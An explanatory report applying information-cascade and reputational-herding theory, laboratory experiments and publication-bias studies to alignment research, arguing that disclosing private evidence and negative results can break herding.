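# Disclosing private evidence and negative results to break herding in alignment research

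## How researchers come to follow each other and keep their evidence to themselves

Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, is a small field with several research agendas. Each agenda is a stated programme of work with an argument for why it would help make AI safe. Nobody knows yet which agendas will succeed, so people deciding what to work on look at what others have chosen. Herding happens when they rely on those choices so heavily that the field crowds into one direction on little evidence. Often someone has evidence that would have warned the others, such as an abandoned experiment or an unspoken doubt. Economists have a theory of why such evidence stays hidden, and several remedies follow from it: publishing failed replications and negative results (findings that a method doesn't do what people hoped, or does no better than a simpler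 one), asking researchers anonymously what they believe, commissioning hostile reviews of agendas, and running prediction markets on research.

Most alignment work now happens inside AI companies and at non-profits, as the news outlet Transformer describes in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Researchers post papers on the preprint server arXiv and discuss much of the work on LessWrong, a rationalist community forum, and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Many share funders, offices and friends. This makes it easy to see what everyone else is doing, which is the first condition for herding in the theory.

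### Three researchers and a new direction

Abhijit Banerjee published one version of the theory in 1992, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published another the same year. In their 2021 survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues reduce it to what they call the simple binary model, which applies to research as follows.

In a simple model, a new research direction is equally likely to be good or bad. Researchers decide one after another whether to join, and each wants to join if it is good and stay out if it is bad. Each has one private signal, which is evidence about the direction that only that person or team can see. Each signal is right 70% of the time, and errors are independent. Everyone sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them.

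Ann chooses first. She has only her own signal, so she follows it, and her choice reveals her signal to Bob. If she joins and Bob's signal is also favourable, he joins too. If his signal is unfavourable, it exactly cancels hers, and he tosses a coin.

Suppose Bob joins and Carol is next. She knows that Ann's signal was favourable and that Bob's probably was, though he may have had an unfavourable one and joined on a coin toss. If the direction is good, the probability that Ann and Bob both join is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 0.595. If it is bad, the probability is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.195. Their joining therefore puts the odds that the direction is good at about three to one. If Carol's own signal is unfavourable, the odds fall to 1.3 to one, which is still a 57% chance that the direction is good, so she joins whichever signal she gets.

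Dan, who comes fourth, can infer that Carol would have joined whatever her own evidence said, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was, so he joins too, and so does the hundredth person after him. This is an information cascade, in which people choose the same action whatever their own evidence says, because what they infer from earlier choices outweighs it. When the choice is what to work on, this report calls it a research cascade. A hundred people may now work on the direction based only on Ann's signal and a probable second one from Bob.

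Two refusals also start a cascade, in which everyone stays out. If Ann and Bob choose differently, their signals cancel and Carol decides as if she were first. At 70% accuracy they do so only 21% of the time, so Carol is usually in a cascade already.

The chance that the cascade is the right one follows from the same steps. With signals of accuracy p, a pair of researchers starts a correct cascade with probability p(p + 1)/2 and cancels out with probability p(1 − p). Pairs that cancel just hand the problem to the next pair, which gives

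P(correct cascade) = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

At p = 0.7 that is about 75%. Ann alone would have been right 70% of the time, so watching everybody else, however many they are, adds five percentage points. If eleven researchers had shared their signals and gone with the majority, they would have been right 92% of the time, and more signals would have moved that figure towards 100%.

The 75% figure assumes that people who are torn flip a coin. In a revised version of the survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues have them follow their own signal instead. Bob's choice then always reveals his signal, and the chance of a correct cascade rises to p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), or 84%.

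| One signal is right | Cascade is right (ties by coin) | Cascade is right (ties by own signal) | Majority of eleven shared signals is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 63% | 69% | 75% |
| 70% | 75% | 84% | 92% |
| 80% | 86% | 94% | 99% |

Under either rule, only the first few people's choices give later people any new information. The outcome also depends heavily on the order of the signals. If the first four arrive as good, good, bad, bad, everyone joins, but if they arrive as bad, bad, good, good, nobody does.

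### How well this fits a research field

Most private signals in research are mundane. One researcher drops a pilot after three weeks because nothing worked, and another finds that a simple baseline beats the new method but never writes it up. A senior person voices doubts at lunch. None of this becomes a public signal, meaning evidence that everyone in the field can see and knows that others can see. Companies also screen research before it is published. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff went through papers before release, and that expecting a refusal affected which projects people took on.

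Researchers are probably worse off than Ann, Bob and Carol in one respect, because they can see papers and new teams but not the people who considered a direction and decided against it. Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck in which people can count those who joined but not those who declined, and have no idea how late they have arrived. In this model, a cascade of staying out cannot start, and in a large population a cascade of joining is certain, whether the direction is good or bad. The result applies less strongly to researchers because papers carry dates, which give them some idea of how late they are. A latecomer who sees few joiners can therefore guess that others considered the direction and declined.

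Getting a signal also takes work, which the basic model ignores. Suppose Bob has to spend a month on a pilot to get his signal. After Ann joins, his confidence is at 70%. A bad result would lower it to 50%, where joining is still as good as staying out. Since no result could give him a reason to stay out, the pilot would be a waste of time. He skips it and copies Ann, and so does everyone after him. TsviBT makes a similar point informally in the LessWrong essay *Dangers of deference*: people who are going to defer anyway have little reason to look for information.

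In other respects the model fits research less well. Ann decides once and never learns how things turned out, whereas researchers see results and change topics, so wrong cascades should be shorter-lived than in the model. Researchers can also give a topic only part of their time, such as a tenth. If that share varies smoothly with their belief, it reveals the evidence behind their choice and no cascade forms. But outsiders rarely see how much time a researcher gave a topic, only the resulting paper.

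Researchers also talk to each other a great deal, which surely helps. But Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that wrong cascades still occur if asking a predecessor for their reasons takes even a little effort, because at some point copying is easier than asking. Talk can also do harm when people pass on opinions without the evidence behind them. Someone who hears five colleagues praise an agenda may count five pieces of evidence when all five got the idea from the same person. In the simple model, people in a cascade know that it rests on very little evidence, but people who double-count in this way can become sure of something false.

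Differences in skill also lead researchers to follow each other. If Ann's signal is even slightly more accurate than the others', Bob defers to her outright, and the whole field ends up relying on her signal alone. The survey calls such people "fashion leaders" and gives the example of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, where judges voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the juniors from simply following. Alignment research has no such rule. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has complained of roughly this pattern. According to Transformer, he called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Hendrycks is a critic of the agenda, and settling whether the surge was herding would take evidence about what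 the researchers who joined it privately believed.

Economists have tested whether people behave like Carol in laboratory experiments, using signals such as coloured balls. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 of these experiments and found that the average player went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded two to one. A rational player would switch at anything above even odds. In a comment on that paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) recalculated the odds using the signals' true accuracy and found a smaller bias, with half of players switching once the chance of being wrong reached 61%. Carol's signal has a 57% chance of being wrong, just short of that threshold. If Bob had followed his own signal when torn, the chance would be 70%, and most players in her position would switch. Real cascades therefore probably start a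 little later than in the model and carry somewhat more information.

In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) had 1,000 AI agents read the titles and abstracts of 114 economics papers and choose which to read in full. Half of the agents could see how often earlier agents in their group had picked each paper. Those agents collectively chose 73 different papers, while the agents who saw no counts chose 90. In a second experiment, randomly selected papers started with five fake selections. Later agents picked these papers 60% of the time, compared with 14% for the rest. The agents were all copies of one model reading the same abstracts, so they had little private evidence to suppress, and this is not a cascade in the strict sense. But the second experiment shows that a visible count can strongly influence choices even when it is fake.

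### When people follow for the sake of their reputation

Some researchers join a popular agenda while privately thinking it is a mistake. Reputational herding means following others to avoid looking foolish or out of step, rather than because their choices are informative. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their standing in the labour market can find it rational to mimic other managers' investments and ignore what they themselves know. A doctoral student who suspects that a popular agenda is a dead end is in much the same position. If the student stays and the agenda fails, everyone who worked on it shares the blame, but a student who leaves for something unpopular and fails there takes the blame alone.

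The two kinds of herding look the same from outside but call for different remedies. An information cascade rests on so little evidence that modest new evidence can overturn it. When pressure to conform holds a practice in place, evidence helps less, because people already have it and are afraid to use it. They need protection, such as anonymity or a commission that makes criticism their job. Asking them to publish negative results under their own names does not remove the fear that kept them quiet.

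*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* proposes a model in which a high reputation makes people less likely to herd, because it gives them confidence in their own signals and protects them if things go badly. The researchers tested this on stock analysts by comparing award winners with runners-up of similar ability. The model also predicts more herding where experts hold highly correlated information. If these predictions carry over to alignment, early-career researchers who all read the same forum are the most likely to keep quiet.

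### The LessWrong questions of 2019

LessWrong's alignment community has long known about information cascades. In March 2019 two members, Ben Pace and a user then called jacobjacob and now Bird Concept, posted a series of linked questions about them, with a prize pool of up to $800. They asked how much harm cascades do, how to model them when beliefs are a matter of degree, and how a community could respond. Their question about how common cascades are in communities that try to make intellectual progress, *Distribution of info-cascades across fields?* (2019), drew two comments and no answers. The question about how to respond drew twelve comments, according to LessWrong's index of posts on information cascades.

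jacobjacob and Pace paid out the full $800, of which $300 went to answers about responding. The user rossry received $250 for summarising economic research on rewards that depend on a proposal reaching a threshold of votes, which gave jacobjacob ideas for new kinds of forecasting tournament. David Manheim received $50 for pointing to a supply-chain game that lets players practise dealing with something like a cascade. Neither of them proposed getting researchers to release evidence they were sitting on.

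### Two tests for a remedy

A remedy for herding has to make private evidence public, so this is the first thing to check. Publishing a negative result adds little if everyone in the field has already heard about it, and an anonymous survey adds nothing if respondents repeat the consensus.

The second test is whether attention then changed in a way that it would not have otherwise. Attention means how much a field puts into a direction, measured by papers, staff, funding and teams' stated plans. This test is much harder than the first, because research fields also shift for other reasons, such as new models or a funder's change of mind. For example, a team might publish disappointing results on sparse autoencoders (small networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active units, each of which people hope stands for one concept) and then move to other work. If other teams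 also leave, they may be responding to the paper, or they may already have been leaving. Dates and the reasons those teams give for moving help to distinguish the two. Attention may also rightly stay where it is, if the hidden evidence comes out and favours the popular direction.

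## What disclosure does to a cascade, and when it makes herding worse

Cascades form because researchers can see what others chose but not what they know. Bikhchandani and colleagues measure the harm this does by comparing two versions of their model. People see only the earlier choices in one version, as Bob and Carol did, and also see the signals behind those choices in the other. In both versions, everyone ends up making the same choice. They eventually settle on the right one if signals are visible, because the evidence keeps accumulating. When only choices are visible, the evidence stops accumulating after the first few people, and everyone who follows often settles on the wrong choice.

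In the example, seeing earlier choices raises later researchers' chance of being right only from 70% to 75%. If they could also see the signals, they would be right almost every time, so seeing choices alone provides less than a fifth of the possible gain. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that this fraction stays below half however accurate the signals are, provided that people whose evidence is evenly balanced toss a coin. Choices also soon stop revealing new evidence, since the chance that eight researchers choose without starting a cascade is about 0.2%.

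No field discloses everything, so it is more useful to know what a single result does once a cascade is under way.

### One failed pilot

After Ann and Bob join, the odds that the direction is good are about 3.05 to 1. Nobody after them reveals anything, so the odds are still 3.05 to 1 after three hundred people have joined.

Suppose Carol's pilot failed and she joined anyway, as the model predicts, but then published the failure. An unfavourable signal is 7/3 times as likely if the direction is bad as if it is good, so the odds that it is good fall to 3.05 × 3/7, or about 1.31 to 1. Eve chooses next. If her own signal is favourable, the odds return to 3.05 to 1 and she joins. If it is unfavourable, they fall to 0.56 to 1, a 36% chance that the direction is good, and she stays out. Her choice again depends on her own evidence, so it gives later researchers new information.

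If Eve joins, the cascade restarts. If she stays out, the next researcher also follows their own signal, and a second refusal in a row starts a cascade of staying out. Across the possible sequences, if the direction is bad, the field eventually leaves it 62% of the time after Carol's disclosure, and would never have left without it. If the direction is good and Carol's pilot failed through bad luck, the field has an 11% chance of abandoning it.

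These figures assume that Bob would have tossed a coin if the evidence were evenly balanced. If researchers follow their own signal in that case instead, the odds are 5.4 to 1 before the disclosure and 2.3 to 1 after it. Either way, Eve's own evidence determines her choice after the disclosure.

Bikhchandani and colleagues call a cascade fragile if disclosing one more signal to everyone could break it, meaning that the next person's choice would depend on their own signal. The disclosed signal is of the same quality as a single person's private signal. It might support the cascade, but in the example it has about a 40% chance of contradicting the cascade and breaking it. In the simple model, every cascade stays fragile however long it lasts.

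A cascade can also break without new evidence about the direction, if people think circumstances may have changed. In the example, it breaks once people see a chance of just over 21% that something, such as a new generation of models, has made the old evidence worthless and put the odds back to even. A field that changes direction shortly after someone publishes a negative result may therefore be reacting to something else.

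### When people count followers as evidence

Eve reacts to Carol's failed pilot because she knows that most of the people ahead of her added no evidence. Outside the model, this is hard to know. Suppose a newcomer sees ten people working on a direction and assumes that each joined because of their own results. The newcomer multiplies ten factors of 7/3 and gets odds of about 4,800 to 1. One published failure cuts the odds to about 2,050 to 1, which doesn't change the decision. Ten published failures would bring the odds back to even, and each person who joins after that would raise the number needed by one.

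| What an observer has seen | Odds if the observer allows for copying | Odds if the observer counts each follower as a signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two people join | 3.05 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 |
| Ten people join | 3.05 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 |
| Ten join and one failure is public | 1.31 to 1 | 2,050 to 1 |
| The observer's own pilot then fails too | 0.56 to 1 | 880 to 1 |

Eyster and Rabin (2010) modeled people who learn from others' actions but forget that those others were also learning from each other. In their model, private signals can be of any strength and each action shows exactly how confident the person is, so rational people would never get stuck. The naive group can still go badly wrong. The second person's confidence already reflects the first person's signal, so the third person, who treats the two as independent, counts the first signal twice. The fourth counts it four times and the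 tenth 256 times. If the first few signals happen to be misleading, the group may never correct itself, however much evidence arrives later.

In their simulations, about 11% of naive groups became certain of the wrong answer. Rational people can also be wrong, but one who starts from even odds has at most about a 1% chance of becoming 99% confident of something false. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”*, found a gap in the proof that naive beliefs always converge to certainty, and repaired it without changing the conclusion.

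Eyster and Rabin also show that if naive people stay fairly confident for a long time, say between 90% and 99%, without ever becoming certain, they are probably wrong. Their double-counting should have made them certain long ago, so a steady run of unfavourable private signals must have been offsetting it. This exact pattern is not worth looking for in a real field, because nobody there is as consistently naive as the people in the model.

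Naive counting also affects which disclosures are worth making. One more failed experiment barely moves someone who thinks they have seen ten successes. Learning that eight of the ten joined without any evidence of their own would move them far more, cutting the odds from 4,800 to 1 to 5.4 to 1. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) describe later work by Eyster and Rabin, which found that rational people should imitate only to a limited extent because earlier imitation makes a crowd's behaviour so redundant as evidence. Researchers would help newcomers discount the crowd by saying why they joined a direction, even if they joined because others had.

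### Disclosure that comes too early

Evidence that reaches everyone at the start can leave a field worse off. Suppose that before Ann chooses, someone publishes a result about the new direction that is right 71% of the time, slightly better than any researcher's own signal. If the result is favourable, the odds are 2.45 to 1 in favour of the new direction. If Ann's own signal is unfavourable, the odds fall only to 1.05 to 1, so she joins either way. Everyone after her is in the same position, so no one's choice reveals their private signal.

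Every researcher is now right 71% of the time. Without the publication, Ann and Bob would have been right 70% of the time and later researchers about 75%, so publishing helps the first two slightly and hurts everyone from Carol onwards. The same thing happens if the early result is unfavourable, except that nobody then tries the direction at all, so publishing a negative result very early can prevent a good idea from being pursued.

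Bikhchandani and colleagues call the general pattern the principle of countervailing adjustment. Better public information helps people directly, but it also leads them to disregard their own signals sooner, which leaves less information for those who come later. The second effect can outweigh the first. In this example, though, an early result that is right more than about 75% of the time leaves later researchers better off, even though they all follow it blindly. The danger is greater if torn researchers would otherwise have followed their own signals. Later researchers would then have been right 84% of the time, so the 71% result lowers their accuracy by 13 percentage points.

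The same result helps if it appears later. Suppose it appears just after a cascade has started, and its publishers would have released it whatever it showed. By then, Ann's and Bob's choices have revealed something about their signals, and the new result adds to that evidence.

| When the 71% result comes out | Later researchers are right (ties by coin) | Later researchers are right (ties by own signal) |
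| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 75% | 84% |
| Before anyone chooses | 71% | 71% |
| Just after a cascade starts | 84% | 89% |

The order in which people speak matters for the same reason. If one researcher has a 71% signal and everyone else has a 70% signal, the field does worst when the better-informed researcher goes first, because everyone copies that person and is right 71% of the time. If the better-informed researcher goes second, the first speaker has already revealed their signal, and the second still follows their own when the two conflict. Later researchers therefore learn both signals and are right 81% of the time. The same logic supports having junior judges vote first, as in the Sanhedrin. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that some modern courts, including those of the US Navy, use similar voting orders.

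In research, well-informed teams often go first. A prominent team announces a direction, and others decide whether to follow before they have tried anything themselves. Even if the team's judgement is better than average, the field may lose more from the pilot studies others skip than it gains from the announcement.

### Researchers who ignore the crowd

Private signals can also become public without disclosure. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2020) prove in *How fragile are information cascades?* that a group can avoid wrong cascades if its members occasionally ignore everyone else and act on their own information. Each such choice reveals a signal the cascade would have hidden.

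Few people need to choose independently for the chance of error to keep falling. In the best policy, the person in position t chooses independently with probability c/t, where c is a constant that Peres and colleagues calculate. If c were 1, about five of the first hundred people would choose independently, and only about two of the next nine hundred. Under this policy, the chance of being wrong shrinks in proportion to 1/t, instead of staying at 25% as in the example.

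Choosing independently helps later researchers but makes the person who does it less accurate. In the example, a researcher who ignores a cascade is right 70% of the time, when copying would have given 75%. Few people would volunteer for that, though a funder could pay them to. Overconfidence can also lead people to rely on their own evidence, without any payment. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Bernardo and Welch in which people who overrate their own information use it more, and so reveal more of it to everyone else.

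### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt ran an influential laboratory test of cascades in 1997. Six participants guessed in turn which of two urns the experimenters had picked. Each saw one ball, which pointed to the right urn two times in three, and knew all the earlier guesses. Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues (2010), in *Fragility of information cascades*, recalculated how often participants followed the others when, in theory, they should have ignored their own ball. The rate was 64% after two identical guesses and 80% after five.

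People therefore hold on to their own signals more than the theory predicts, especially early on. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found from their own experiment that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained choices much better than rational updating. The pooled data show the same tendency, though economists disagree about how much money people lose by it. Weizsäcker estimated that participants earned only 53% of the possible payoff in situations where they should have followed others. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, in a comment on Weizsäcker, put the figure at 87%, using 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants. Participants in their data made the better choice 60% of the time when they should have followed others, and 92% when they should have followed their own signal.

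This stubbornness helps everyone else because it reveals more private signals. Participants also buy more information than theory predicts. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Kübler and Weizsäcker in which each signal cost a small fee. In theory, only the first person should have bought one, but many later participants did too. Researchers may likewise run more of their own pilots than the model in which Bob skips his pilot predicts.

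The evidence on whether disclosure breaks a cascade is less encouraging. In a second experiment, Anderson and Holt drew one or two extra balls in public after the fourth guess, which is about as close as a laboratory gets to publishing a result. In 13 cases, participants had several draws that contradicted an established run of guesses, but the cascade collapsed in only five. Thirteen cases are too few to settle much, so Ziegelmeyer and colleagues designed a larger test.

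Ninety-six students in Strasbourg took part in an experiment. In each round, nine people with weak signals, right two times in three, guessed in sequence. Others with strong signals, right four times in five, watched these guesses and then made their own. A strong signal is as much evidence as two weak ones, so in theory its holder should always follow it, even against a cascade. But participants whose strong signal contradicted a cascade followed their signal only a third of the time, and only 15% of the time after five or more identical guesses.

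In half of the sessions, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also paid participants to report their beliefs. Participants became more confident in a run of identical guesses as it grew longer, although in theory their confidence should have stopped rising once the cascade began. This looks like a milder form of the mistake in Eyster and Rabin's model. Some of the extra confidence is justified, however, because people with weak signals followed a cascade against their own signal only 69% of the time, so each additional follower carried a little information. At that rate, one more follower should multiply the odds that the cascade is right by about 1.13, compared with 1 in the simple theory and 2 for someone who counts every follower as an independent signal. Five more followers should therefore not quite double the odds, while the naive count multiplies them by 32.

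Longer experiments show more correction. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues report that Goeree and co-authors ran sequences of 20 and 40 guesses, in which participants with contrary signals almost always broke a cascade eventually. When the broken cascade had been wrong, the next one was usually right. But when signals were right two times in three, a cascade of a dozen identical guesses had less than a 10% chance of collapsing.

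Together with the theory, these experiments suggest that a negative result helps most in a fairly short window, after a few people have tried a direction for themselves and before many others have followed. The experiments have an important limit as evidence about research, because students guessing about urns have no career invested in the answer. A researcher who has spent three years on a method probably needs more persuading.

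### A field experiment on sharing unfinished work

In *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) tested disclosure on a real technical problem. They recruited 733 mathematicians, programmers and scientists through TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests, and gave them two weeks to write an algorithm for annotating genetic sequences. An automated system scored each submission for speed and accuracy.

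Boudreau and Lakhani randomly assigned participants to three groups. In the final-disclosure group, people could see each other's scores but not each other's code until the contest ended. In the intermediate-disclosure group, everyone could read every submission as soon as it came in. Half of that group's prize money went to people whose earlier work the winners said they had used. The mixed group kept its code private for the first week and shared everything in the second.

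| | Final disclosure | Mixed | Intermediate disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Sharing code immediately produced the best algorithm with much less work. Of the 33 people who submitted in that group, 30 read other people's code, and they looked at an average of 34 submissions each. Their scores rose together as they built on the same promising solutions. But fewer people took part, those who did reported working 10 hours instead of 14, and the group explored fewer approaches. Part of that narrowing comes from lower effort, since a group that submits less will usually try fewer approaches. Boudreau and Lakhani also found signs of convergence, with each active person trying fewer approaches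 and submissions clustering more heavily on a few of them.

They ran each arrangement only once, so luck may account for some of the differences, although the mixed group fell between the other two on every measure in the table. They warn against expecting intermediate disclosure to work best in general. On a problem with many possible solutions that vary in quality, early sharing could lock everyone into a mediocre one.

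That warning applies strongly to alignment research. In the contest, anyone could submit an algorithm and learn how good it was, so people converged on approaches that scored well. Alignment researchers rarely have a score they trust as much, so if they share early results that merely look promising, they may converge just as quickly on something that doesn't work. The contest is also mostly evidence about sharing working code, which others can build on. A negative result is instead a reason for others to stop, and the person who publishes it gets no share of a prize when they do.

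## Publishing negative results and failed replications

Cascades hide both favorable and unfavorable evidence, and publishing habits add a bias toward favorable results. Researchers tend to write up the experiments that worked and drop the ones that failed, so a newcomer who reads every paper on a direction still sees mostly successes. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal called this the file drawer problem in 1979, because the failed studies stay in file drawers. Publishing failed studies can correct the bias, but only if researchers are willing to write them up and others take notice.

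### One success in twenty attempts

Suppose a new method for detecting lies in language models doesn't work. Each team that tests it still has a 5% chance of a positive result through luck, which is the false-positive rate many fields accept. If twenty teams test it, the chance that at least one gets a positive result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The lucky team writes a paper, and the others move on without telling anyone.

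A paper reporting one success would look the same whether one team had tried the method or twenty had tried it and nineteen had failed, but a reader should draw opposite conclusions in the two cases. Suppose half of all such methods work, and a test succeeds 80% of the time if the method works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. One success then puts the odds at 16 to 1 that the method works. Each failure is nearly five times as likely if the method doesn't work (95% against 20%), so one success and nineteen failures put the odds at about 450 billion to 1 against it.

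| Attempts, of which one succeeded | Odds that the method works (a working method passes 80% of tests) | Odds that the method works (a working method passes 40% of tests) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 2 | 3.4 to 1 | 5.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.7 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 6 | 1 to 150 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 20 | 1 to 450 billion | 1 to 770 |

Someone who has read only the successful paper can't tell which row applies, and will probably assume the first. A suspicious reader may know that failures go unpublished, but can't work out how much to discount the success without knowing how many teams tried.

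If the tests are reliable, publishing two of the nineteen failures is enough to turn the odds against the method. With the less reliable tests in the right-hand column it takes five, since a failure may just mean that the team made a mistake. A negative result is therefore much more informative if the team explains how hard it tried, for instance which models and settings it used and whether its code could reproduce a result that everyone accepts.

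The same problem can arise inside one team, when a researcher tries twenty versions of an experiment and reports only the one that worked. The researcher has to state in the paper how many versions they tried, because publishing more papers doesn't fix this problem.

### Why researchers keep failures to themselves

Unpublished studies are usually impossible to count. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits were able to trace 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012 because they had all been run by TESS, a US programme that archives every study it runs. TESS runs survey experiments for social scientists on representative samples of Americans, and reviewers vet every proposal. About 60% of the experiments with strong results were published, compared with 20% of those with null results, where most or all of the hypotheses had failed. Null results made up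 22% of the experiments but less than 10% of the published articles.

Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, so journals were not the main obstacle. Among the studies they did write up, the strength of the result made no significant difference to publication, though they may have picked the null results with the best chances. Franco and colleagues also had emails from 26 researchers explaining why they had not written a paper. Fifteen had given up because they thought a null result was unpublishable, even if they found it interesting themselves, and nine had put other projects first. The remaining two had later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. As in the twenty-teams example, their null results went unpublished, even though they came from the better experiments.

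Credit matters as well as effort. *The state of null results* reports a 2024 survey of 11,069 researchers by the publisher Springer Nature. Of all respondents, 85% called sharing null results important. Just over half had produced null results, and of those, 68% had shared them in some form but only 30% had submitted any to a journal. Among people who had published null results in a journal, 72% reported some benefit, such as a new hypothesis or a collaboration, and 20% reported a harm or worry, mostly about their reputation or career. Respondents to a survey about null results probably think better of them than most researchers do, and Springer Nature benefits from journal submissions. Even so, the gap between what these researchers favour and what they do is large.

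Many researchers aren't sure they have found anything. Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues surveyed 316 scientists anonymously for *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021), and 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their own published findings. The loss of confidence was public in only 17% of these cases. Of those who had kept quiet, 68% said they weren't sure enough to speak up, 46% thought the finding had attracted too little attention to bother speaking up, a third worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings, and 24% worried about how others would see them. The respondents were volunteers from academic mailing lists and social media, so the exact figures may not hold for other groups.

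If alignment researchers are similar, fear for their reputation only partly explains why they don't publish negative results. Anonymity would help with that fear, but it wouldn't help someone who isn't sure whether the method or their own code failed. That person needs somewhere to publish the result without vouching for it.

Their caution is sometimes justified. In *Beyond the null*, Schweinfurth and Frommen (2024) support publishing negative findings but warn that researchers have paid little attention to false negatives. An alignment team might test a method on a model too small for it to work, report a failure, and put others off a good idea, as Carol's unlucky pilot could in the earlier example.

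A failed replication raises different problems from a team's own null result. Publishing a null result often reveals an attempt that other researchers didn't know about. A replication tests a claim they already know, so its relevance is obvious, but it also attracts opponents. The original researchers can reply that the replicators did something differently, and they may be right. The original researchers also know things about their study that replicators can't easily find out, such as which analyses they tried first. In Rohrer and colleagues' survey, 52% of those who had lost confidence in a finding blamed practices such as selective reporting, which outsiders would struggle to detect.

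### Promising to publish before the results are in

In a registered report, reviewers assess the question and the design, and the journal commits to publishing before the results are known. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

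The 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. If every hypothesis in those papers were true and each test had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, only 80% of the results would be positive. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because researchers choose which format to use. They may choose registered reports for hypotheses they think are unlikely or for checking findings they already doubt, which would lower the success rate even if other papers had no publication bias. Scheel and colleagues consider several explanations and say that reduced publication bias or fewer false positives plausibly contributed.

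Alignment researchers mostly publish preprints and forum posts, so there is often no editor to promise publication whatever the result. A funder could do something similar by paying for an experiment on condition that the team writes up the outcome. Franco and colleagues suggest that funders penalise researchers who don't write up funded studies. Formal review of the design could take longer than a three-week pilot. Such review makes more sense for large experiments whose outcome will influence many people and which few teams have the resources to repeat.

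Opening a journal for negative results may not achieve much on its own. One scientist interviewed for *Behind the scenes with genomics researchers* (2024) had been on the editorial board of such a journal, which lasted less than two years because too few people submitted papers. That fits what Franco and colleagues found, since a new journal doesn't help if researchers never write up their negative results. *Ending publication bias*, a consensus statement from 2025, calls earlier efforts "fragmentary and largely unsuccessful" and asks funders, institutions and publishers to act together. Journals are still trying, and Fessenden (2026), in *Reframing "disappointing" data at Life Science Alliance*, introduced a collection of null results in biology, on subjects from cancer genetics to inflammation.

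### Whether anyone stops citing a failed finding

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examines citations to 80 papers that three large replication projects had tested. The papers came from leading psychology and economics journals and from *Nature* and *Science*. Those that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated, and the gap did not close after the replication results were published. Only 12% of later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure.

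Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards to results they find interesting, though their data can't establish the cause. Whatever the cause, the more popular findings in their sample were less reliable, which counts against using popularity as a guide to quality.

Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, looked more closely at four well-known effects in psychology. They chose cases where the replication was far stronger evidence than the original, with samples 23 to 211 times as large, and read the papers that cited the originals. One was the facial feedback effect, the idea that making an expression can influence how a person feels. After the failed replication, the share of favourable citations to the original study fell from 88% to 78%, and the share of unfavourable ones rose from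 0% to 7%. For ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use, the favourable share of citations to the original 1998 paper fell only from 79% to 77%. Only about a fifth of the papers that cited the 1998 paper also cited the replication.

Across all the cases, 60 papers cited both studies and still cited the original favourably, and about half explained why. Hardwicke and colleagues collected 58 counterarguments, 45 of which were that the replication had used different methods or that the effect appeared only under certain conditions. This defence can be legitimate, but researchers can raise it against almost any replication, because no two experiments are identical. In machine learning, sharing code and models could make the defence easier to test.

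Two other studies found little effect. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 articles and estimated that a failed replication reduced citations by 5% to 9% relative to a successful one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the papers citing the originals cited the replication. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, found that citations changed little across 95 replications. But both studies used the same replication project, published in 2015, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy took some of their papers from it too. Counting the three studies as separate evidence would be the double-counting mistake from Eyster and Rabin's model.

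A larger and more encouraging study, *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023), compared the citations of 228 papers before and after they failed to replicate, allowing for the way citations normally rise and fall with a paper's age. It estimated a 14% decline, which grew over time. The earlier studies may have been too small to detect an effect of that size. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that some of the decline could have other causes, such as growing distrust of small experiments in general. Taking these studies together, I think the correction is modest and slow, perhaps around a tenth of citations.

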